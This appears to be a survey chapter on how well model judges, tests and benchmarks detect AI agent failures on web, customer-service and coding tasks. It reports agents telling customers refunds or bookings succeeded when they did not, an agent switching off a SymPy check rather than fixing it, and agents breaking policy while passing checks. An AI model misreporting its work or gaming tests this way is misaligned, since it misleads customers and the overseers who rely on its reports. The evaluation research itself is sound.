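| Judge | Successes passed (of 92) | Failures passed (of 200) | Success F1 | Looping F1 | Side-effect F1 |
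|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 81 | 43 | 75.0 | 84.9 | None flagged |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 72.3 | 88.6 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 50 | 6 | 67.6 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 50.0 | 83.6 | 34.0 |

Kev-4B had the highest F1 for success, but it passed seven times as many failures as Opus 5.5 did. The true success rate was 32%, while Kev-4B's verdicts implied 42% and Opus 5.5's implied 19%. These differences partly reflect how readily each judge passes a run. Opus 5.5 was also better at ranking successes above failures, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with Kev-4B's 0.887. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision roughly matched GPT-5.6's, Kev-4B passed only 29% of the successes. A developer who wants to avoid false passes would therefore do better with one of the larger judges.

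Looping is probably easy to detect because the evidence is in the list of actions. If an agent clicks the same button eight times and nothing changes, a judge can see the problem without fully understanding the task. Side effects may be harder to detect because they can appear on pages the judge never sees. They are also hard to define, because a user who asks an agent to change a delivery address doesn't usually list everything that should stay the same.

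The low scores for side effects are partly due to their rarity, since only 19 of the 292 runs had any. A judge that flagged 80% of runs with side effects and 15% of runs without them would have an F1 of 82 if half of the runs had side effects, but only 40 if 19 in 292 did. AUROC doesn't depend on how common side effects are, and Kev-4B's was 0.617 for side effects compared with 0.930 for looping. That suggests side effects really are harder to judge than looping, although 19 cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

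### Answers that the agent never checked

A web agent can give a good answer without looking it up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had agents answer 220 requests using real English and Korean websites. People listed the facts an agent would have to see on each site to justify an answer. Two annotators independently wrote these lists for 50 requests, and their lists were equivalent for 48, so the criterion was fairly reproducible.

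The benchmark measures success at three levels. Task success requires only a useful answer. Evidence success also requires that the agent saw the listed facts, and grounded success adds the requirement that what it saw supports the main claims in its answer. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash achieved task success in 83.2% of runs but grounded success in only 48.6%.

In one run, a user with a background in finance and no technical experience wanted a beginner-friendly certificate in data analytics from Coursera, an online course website. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The home page showed the certificate, but the agent never opened the page that would have shown whether it suited beginners. The run achieved task success but not evidence success.

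Nam and colleagues compared three model judges with human annotators on 126 runs. The table shows how many times each judge disagreed with the annotators at each level.

| Level of success | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Evidence | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Grounded | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Most disagreements about evidence and grounding concerned tasks that depended on icons, photos or layout. In one evidence error, all three judges rejected a run in which the agent had recommended a table with a round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both details, but the judges worked from a text summary that left them out.

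Another agent used a weather site's search to find that Oklahoma City had no active storm warnings. The human annotator and one judge accepted the answer. The other two judges rejected it because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page, a step the annotator considered unnecessary.

The close agreement on task success doesn't show that the answers were correct. At this level, the judge was instructed not to reject an answer just because some of its claims were unsupported, so it could accept an unchecked answer such as the Coursera recommendation. Evidence success is a stricter test, but like the labels in *OSReward*, it can count a correct answer as a failure.

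Agreement with people also depended heavily on whether the model judged from text or from screenshots. The main judge turned each screenshot into text, including descriptions of icons and images, and then assessed the whole run from that text. Its agreement with people was 89% to 97%, depending on the length of the run. When the same model judged the same runs directly from screenshots, agreement was 58% to 72%. The direct versions had to shrink the images or look at a few at a time, so they could miss small details or connections between distant steps.

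### Letting the judge inspect the result

A judge that can inspect the result doesn't have to rely on the agent's record. *AJ-Bench* (April 2026) compares judges with and without this ability on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. For tasks involving files, databases or office documents, the test replays the agent's actions to restore the final state. The judge can then open files, query the database or click through the document. For search tasks, it can use a browser to check the agent's claims.

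When the task is to move an image to the right side of a slide, the agent's record contains the coordinates of a drag, but the drag may have missed the image or moved something else. In one run, the judge clicked on the image and found that its left edge was to the right of the slide's centre, which confirmed that the image was on the right side.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for two models judging with and without tools.

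| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
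| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both judges improved on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. The gains were largest for presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points). This may be because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks how a slide looks, whereas the intended change is written out in a database command. Some figures are uncertain because there were only 24 trajectories for text documents, and DeepSeek-V3.2's results varied so much between runs that its gain there could be due to chance.

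Tools didn't always help the judges. In a smaller test, four other models judged three kinds of task, and tools improved 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files, which fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The software that runs the judge also mattered. When GPT-5 mini used a different framework for broad web searches, it scored 51.1 with tools, almost 10 points below its score without them.

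More reasoning didn't reliably help judges that had tools either. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 with low reasoning, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Allowing more interactions with the environment did raise scores, especially when the original limit was low.

These results come close to isolating the effect of evidence. For the search tasks, the prompts set almost the same criterion with and without tools. The main difference was that the judge was instructed to rely on its own knowledge when it had no tools and to check claims in a browser when it did. Clearer wording therefore explains little of the 5 to 19 point gains on these tasks.

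*AJ-Bench* gave judges more evidence and *RubricBench* gave them a clearer criterion, in each case what they were most likely to lack, so the results don't show that evidence generally matters more than the criterion. *AJ-Bench* excludes office tasks with subjective instructions and file and database tasks with ambiguous descriptions, so clearer wording would have had less room to help. On *RubricBench*, the criterion was often unclear but both answers were fully visible, and a human rubric raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. The sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable because they use different measures and tasks.

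### Errors that remain when the judge can look

Access to tools reduced false fails more consistently than false passes. On presentations, GPT-5 mini wrongly rejected 67% of successes without tools and 29% with them, but the share of failures it passed barely changed, from 14% to 16%. On deep web searches, tools made DeepSeek-V3.2 much less likely to reject correct items, but the share of incorrect items it accepted rose from 21% to 36%. On spreadsheets, however, the share of failures GPT-5 mini passed fell from 37% to 9%.

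On files, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed about half of the failed runs whether or not it had tools. Tools raised its F1 by 12 points, almost entirely because it accepted more of the successful runs. A developer who wanted the judge to catch failures would therefore gain little from the tools, despite the higher F1.

Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's mistakes with tools came from misreading what the tools returned or reasoning badly about correct evidence. These two kinds of mistake made up about 94% of its errors on deep web searches. It rarely chose the wrong tool or failed to use one.

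In one case, an agent was supposed to fix a bug in a computer-vision program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file, but it spent much of its effort analysing the agent's change and so never checked the line with the wrong dimensions, which was the bug.

In another task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, found seven duplicate pairs and correctly located every copy. It then considered whether "all" included the copies left behind and decided that the agent's interpretation was defensible. The official check required every copy to move, so the run failed. More access wouldn't have helped, because the judge already had the facts but chose the wrong criterion.

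## Customer-service agents that report success they did not achieve

A customer-service agent can change bookings, orders and payments in a company's database, and it tells the customer what it has done. The benchmark *tau2-bench* tests such agents in simulated conversations, with one language model playing the customer and another acting as the agent. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the state the task requires. The agent's closing message is only a proxy for that state, because an agent can announce a refund without issuing one.

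### A refund that never reached the card

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 tau2-bench runs by agents from eight model families. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of either. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, so the airline may not notice the failure until then.

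The database check marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. Advani searched the agents' closing messages in these runs for phrases that claimed success, such as "successfully" or "refund of" followed by an amount, and for phrases that admitted failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. The $686 message contains a claim and no admission, so it counts as a false success. A message with an admission and no claim counts as an honest failure, and messages with both or neither are ambiguous.

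| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

False success may be rare in telecom because the simulated customer can check the result. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The rate of false success also varied between agents, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but it often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

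### What the specification added

Advani asked five models to judge about 95 false successes and 105 real successes. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed the customer's task and give its confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 means a judge separated the two groups no better than chance.

The judges saw either the whole record or a version without the closing message. Of three other prompts, one gave them a checklist, one left out everything the agent had said, and one told them to go through the record turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the whole record with the task's full specification, which listed the expected actions.

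| Judge | Whole record | No closing message | Whole record and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

The other three prompts gave scores between 0.458 and 0.605, so no configuration exceeded 0.65. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it, citing the change in Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.640 without the specification to 0.632 with it. But the record that gave 0.640 also lacked the closing message, which the other record included. With the closing message in both records, the specification raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529. With only about 200 runs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

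Knowing the full criterion therefore helped these judges a little at most, whereas human rubrics raised accuracy by more than 20 points on *RubricBench*. Many of the remaining mistakes were probably errors in applying the criterion, since the record included the agent's tool calls and the system's responses, which are often enough to work out the system's state. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a model inferred the state after each tool call in simulated conversations, and human annotators found 92% of 50 sampled states correct.

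### How a confident ending affects the verdict

Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. As evidence, Advani compares false successes with honest failures. Both are failures, so a perfect judge would rate them alike and have an AUROC of 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed. This alone doesn't prove that confident claims mislead judges, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but the pattern remained when Advani removed the explicit admissions.

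A more direct test changed only the closing message. GPT-4o rewrote the endings of failed runs that the agent had reported honestly, so that they claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. A confident ending can therefore turn a correct verdict into a false pass, but it did so in only about a quarter of these runs. The ending also can't explain why the judges did so badly when they didn't see it.

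Judges may check an agent's actions without comparing them with what it told the customer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took 100 correct runs at a simulated support desk and made copies with one fault each. A 14-billion-parameter judge, told to check every step, found all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs. It flagged only 9 of the 50 promises Mohammadi added to replies, and eight of those 9 contained the same sentence.

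The same judge was also worse at finding faults outside the reply when it saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply. The gap between the rates at which it flagged these faulty runs and the correct originals fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. Every correct run followed the same six steps, so this desk was much easier to judge than tau2-bench.

To check that false success wasn't just a product of the phrase search, Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate email, payment and shopping apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a record. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail", so it isn't the rate for the whole benchmark.

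The judges saw the sequence of calls the agent had made to the apps. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC, 0.537, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.368 to 0.274 as it received the task and then a checklist. Advani suggests that the judges took long, complex sequences as a sign of completion. That explanation doesn't fit the easiest tasks, where false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37.

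The AppWorld scores also don't show that the judges missed the failures. All 200 runs in this test had failed, and the AUROC measured how well the judges separated runs where the agent claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained simple classifiers to recognise false successes from the words and word pairs in a conversation. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.85. On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of calls reached 0.95, but it separated two kinds of failure rather than failure from success.

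The classifiers had learned from labelled runs while the judges received no examples, which probably accounts for much of the difference on tau2-bench. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the average to 0.83.

The way Advani selected the runs may also have favoured the classifiers. Every false success had to contain a claim of success and no refusal, but the real successes could end in any way, including with a refusal when that was the right outcome. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by recognising messages that announce an action, and "has been" and "successfully" were among its most useful features. A judge asked whether the agent completed the customer's task may mark a correct refusal as a failure.

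Advani tested whether the classifier was merely repeating the phrase search. Removing its 30 most important features barely changed its AUROC (0.940 to 0.939). A version without access to the closing message still scored 0.924, so the signal extends beyond that message. But the rest of the conversation can also reveal whether the task called for an action or a refusal, so withholding the closing message doesn't completely remove the advantage.

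One of the headline comparisons is misleading. Advani reports that flagging 10% of runs for human review catches 72% of false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. The share of false successes in each sample follows from the published figures:

$$\text{share of false successes}=\frac{\text{share flagged}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

This gives a false-success share of about 7% of runs for the classifier (0.10 × 0.50/0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.10 × 0.58/0.13). If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the classifier still leads on that measure.

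The labels also contain some errors. A person who checked 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase search's labels on 91.5% of them. The benchmark's verdict can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the others. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708, but the benchmark's expected answer was $1,628, which included the cost of reservations the customer had asked to cancel. If the agent's closing message also announced the cancellations, Advani's method would label this correct run a false success.

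### Newer judges and satisfied customers

More recent judges did better on a broader test. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 versions of agents from six providers on about 3,700 tau2-bench runs. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the customer's goal, the conversation and the tool calls. The judge's rubric put compliance with company policy first and solving the customer's problem second.

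In a separate test, the model rated how satisfying each conversation would feel to an ordinary shopper, using only the conversation itself. Three people rated 150 conversations in the same way. A rating of at least 5 out of 7 counted as a pass.

| Source of the rating | Failures among all runs | Failures among passed runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with policy and goal | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
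| Opus 4.8 as a shopper | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| People's satisfaction | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |

Human satisfaction ratings gave no useful information about whether an agent had succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested an agent that they stopped after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, but people gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.64 out of 7, the highest among the four agents the team had deliberately weakened the most. The raters were told to score how it felt to be served and couldn't see the tool calls, so these ratings don't show that people are poor judges of success.

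The judge given the policy halved the failure rate among the runs it passed, but the published counts imply that it passed only about 53% of the successes, along with about 20% of the failures. A developer relying on it would report a success rate of about 40% when the true rate was 60%.

These results don't conflict with Advani's, mainly because the two studies tested different failures. Bodhwani and colleagues included runs in which the agent admitted failure or was obviously incompetent. When a test mixes two kinds of failure, a judge's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common they are. A judge that scored 0.60 on false successes and 0.90 on honest failures would score 0.75 overall if the two were equally common. A judge could therefore match Opus 4.8's 0.73 and still detect false success poorly.

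Opus 4.8 missed some false successes. One customer wanted to change every pending T-shirt order to a small purple shirt. The agent said it had completed both changes, but it had left a pending order unchanged. Opus 4.8 gave the run 7 out of 7, and the human raters gave it 5.5 for satisfaction.

The broader test was also easier because the agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the weakest agents. Of the 150 conversations that people rated, 57.3% were failures. The failure rate was not much lower, at 47.6%, among those that Opus 4.8 judged successful.

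It isn't clear how much the age of the judges matters. Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, and its average scores ranked the 25 agents almost as accurately as Opus 4.8's (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). But averaging over many runs hides errors on individual runs. When two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time. Neither study tested the newer judges on false successes alone.

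Judges can catch a false claim when the criterion specifies which fact to check. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a judge with written criteria for each task generally noticed when an agent claimed success without doing the work. In one case, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. The judge had to inspect only that call, whereas in the T-shirt case it had to compare the agent's changes with a full list of the customer's pending orders.

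### Learning a rubric from known outcomes

Researchers can also use labelled runs to write a better rubric. Quinn and colleagues tried this with runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged 85 training runs using a general rubric. After receiving feedback on which verdicts were wrong, it revised the rubric to describe visible signs of success, without mentioning the labels. The system kept the version that did best on another 26 runs. The five criteria in that version included verifying the order, carrying out the request and using the tools without errors.

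On 52 failed runs in the final test, false passes fell from 9 to 6, a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. In one of the three runs that the new rubric caught, a booking call had returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

This is weak evidence that the learned rubric is better. If the two rubrics were equally reliable, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. With either rubric, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 real successes. On WebShop, a benchmark for shopping agents, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

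Showing the judge labelled runs directly didn't work either. When Quinn and colleagues added four labelled examples to the general rubric, false passes rose from 9 to 17. They tested only this small judge, and a stronger one might learn more from the same labels.

### Correct results that break procedure

A database check can also miss failures, because it covers only the final state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that tau-bench had counted as successes. They gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the task's ground truth and the full record of each run, and had GPT-5 judge six requirements, including whether the agent followed the policy, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done.

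| Agent | Airline success | Airline, all six met | Retail success | Retail, all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement, depending on the agent and domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking but a lower one once all six requirements applied.

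In one run, a customer changing to a cheaper flight asked for the refund as a certificate. The system rejected this, so the agent sent the refund to a gift card without asking the customer. The agent also said that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m. The benchmark recorded a success because the final booking matched the required one. This is a specification error, because the benchmark's criterion left out things that mattered to the customer.

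Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed a violation in about 95% of them. This measures how often the judge's flags were correct, but not how many violations it missed. The range of 27% to 78% also depends on counting every violation, however minor, as disqualifying.

Some of the fault lay with the benchmark. In one task, an agent correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered a new booking that the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark's check rejected any change to the database, so the run counted as a success only because the booking never happened.

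Procedure matters even more where the law prescribes it. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance and four other regulated areas. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 13.8% of runs. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so, but the filed dispute looks the same whether or not the agent did this.

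Yu and colleagues used fixed rules to check things such as the order of steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to check what the agent told the customer. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge's verdict on 88.3% of them. By the expert's labels, the agent had broken the procedure in about 10 of the 33 runs that the judge passed. The team had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new runs.

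The results also depend heavily on which rules the scoring includes. When GPT-5.4 could submit customers' requests itself, 0.8% of its runs achieved the right outcome and followed the full procedure. The figure rose to 18.3% when Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the rules about how to submit a request.

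## Code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

Software tests are an explicit criterion that a computer can check. Each test runs part of a program and compares the result with what its author expected. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want a change to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. Passing the tests is therefore only a proxy for what they want.

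### How SWE-bench decides

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from problems that developers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to judge its change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once a change fixes the problem. The second set passes before and after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. A change counts as a success only if it passes every test in both sets.

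The widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research group's own runs of the benchmark, puts the remaining error rate at 5 to 10%.

The original developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so the tests may miss mistakes in a different fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix modified. When they ran all of each project's tests on passing changes from three agents, an average of 7.8% of those changes failed.

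Wang and colleagues then had a model write new tests to find differences between the agents' changes and the human fixes, and found some in 29.6% of the passing changes. A difference isn't always a mistake, but in a sample of 77 such changes, 28.6% were certainly wrong. One task was to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library that, in a certain mode, rejected ordinary points because a check misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. The human fix corrected the check, but the agent turned it off in that mode, so the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. They estimate that undetected mistakes raised the three agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

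*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more mistakes by adding tests designed to catch plausible but wrong solutions. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and the added tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Stricter tests can introduce their own errors. In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 changes passed that would fail if the password were a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, didn't mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might allow for them anyway, but a reviewer could consider the stricter test unfair.

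### What the maintainers accepted

Adding more tests can't show whether maintainers would want the code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects judged this (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their code. The AI-written changes came from agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

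The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or request revisions. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. Hiding the source matters because reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed automatic checks.

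The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The human changes all passed the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

After this adjustment, the test scores still averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores. The standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty, was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but produced acceptable changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

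METR assumed that the maintainers would have refused any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes from 27 tasks. A valid change had failed the tests on only one task, although METR hadn't chosen the 31 changes at random.

The adjustment is a simple version of the earlier correction for a judge's error rates. It treats every merged human change as good, so the maintainers pass 68% of good changes ($q_1 = 0.68$), and it assumes that they never accept a bad one ($q_0 = 1$). The formula then becomes $\theta = p/0.68$. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% could mean that as few as 41% of the changes were good:

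$$\theta=\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.68-0.10}\approx 0.41.$$

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its rough 95% confidence interval is 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the same example between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. But it is too small to account for the whole gap, since even a baseline of 55% would adjust the average acceptance rate from 23% to only 42%, well below the 58% that passed the tests.

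The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between their gaps could reflect the projects' standards or how strict each maintainer was.

### Why they refused changes that had passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, and others broke unrelated code. The tests were supposed to catch these faults, so these were false passes even if all that matters is whether the code works. Other changes were too long or didn't follow the project's standards, neither of which the tests checked.

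The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to passing with poor code quality, while the share of acceptable changes hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. A developer who saw only the test results would have overestimated the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and missed most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

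The criterion for success also greatly affects how long a task an agent seems able to handle. METR estimated the length of task that each model would complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These estimates are less certain than the gap in scores because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length.

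### Close to finished, but refused

METR also asked the maintainers to rate each change from 0 to 100% for its progress towards something they would merge. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, although the maintainers had rejected almost a third of them.

The table compares acceptance with a rating of at least 80%. The figures for AI-written changes follow from METR's published averages and are approximate.

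| | Human changes | AI-written changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 68% | 40% |
| Rated at least 80% of the way | 85% | 60% |

At least 17% of the human-written changes were therefore refused but rated as nearly ready. A refusal meant that the maintainer asked for revisions, which is normal in code review and may involve only a small correction. If a maintainer accepts changes rated 90% or higher, a change rated 88% and one rated 20% both count as refused, so the verdicts alone don't show whether a change needed a new variable name or a rewrite.

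The ratings suggest that maintainers can recognise substantial progress even when they wouldn't accept the code. *OSWorld-Pro* seems to show the reverse, with annotators agreeing more about completion than about progress. This may be because completing a subgoal such as adding a slide has a clear definition, whereas each maintainer decides what is good enough to merge.

High ratings don't show that maintainers judge progress more consistently than they judge acceptance. Testing that would require two maintainers to rate the same changes independently, but in METR's study the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes. A reviewer who rated almost everything 90% would also produce a high average. The maintainers did distinguish between changes, since they rated AI-written ones lower, but they might not have agreed with one another about the same change.

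The 68% baseline also combines several sources of disagreement. Maintainers might refuse a change that a colleague had accepted or that met an older standard. They might also refuse one because they no longer had the original discussion or couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR describes all this as noise, but a project whose standards have risen would consistently refuse some old changes.

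### What METR's result leaves open

Human developers usually revise their code after a review, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code or that they do worse than people under equal conditions. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems.

The study covered part of one benchmark and used one agent set-up. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so later models may do better. METR found that the adjusted gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the growth was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that there was a gap, but weak evidence about whether the gap has grown or shrunk since.

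The review conditions could have biased the result in either direction. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which probably favoured the agents because projects normally require tests. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already in their projects. That could have raised the human baseline and made the agents look worse.

In a smaller study published in August 2025, METR took missing tests into account. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which METR had previously used in an experiment on developers' speed. The agent's changes passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge.

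| Problem | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The test results were a good guide to whether the core function worked, but not to the other problems. However, four passing changes are too few to measure the rates. METR estimated that those four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original developers needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have been a useful start. These estimates are rough because the people who made them didn't maintain the projects.

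The later study covered far more changes and had real maintainers and a human baseline. Its tasks were also much smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines compared with more than 500 in the first study. The difference between "none acceptable" and "roughly half unacceptable" therefore doesn't measure progress between the two studies.

### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had chosen tasks likely to have problems, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of it.

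In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention and a good solution didn't need. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that solved the problem but named the function something else would fail before the tests checked its work.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the human fix solved three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so agents often made the requested fix and still failed.

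This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of 27 tasks, but the two studies used different standards. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject working code, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular change. A change can work, fail an unfair test and still be too badly written to accept. METR's sample was also small and didn't focus on the tasks that agents found hardest.

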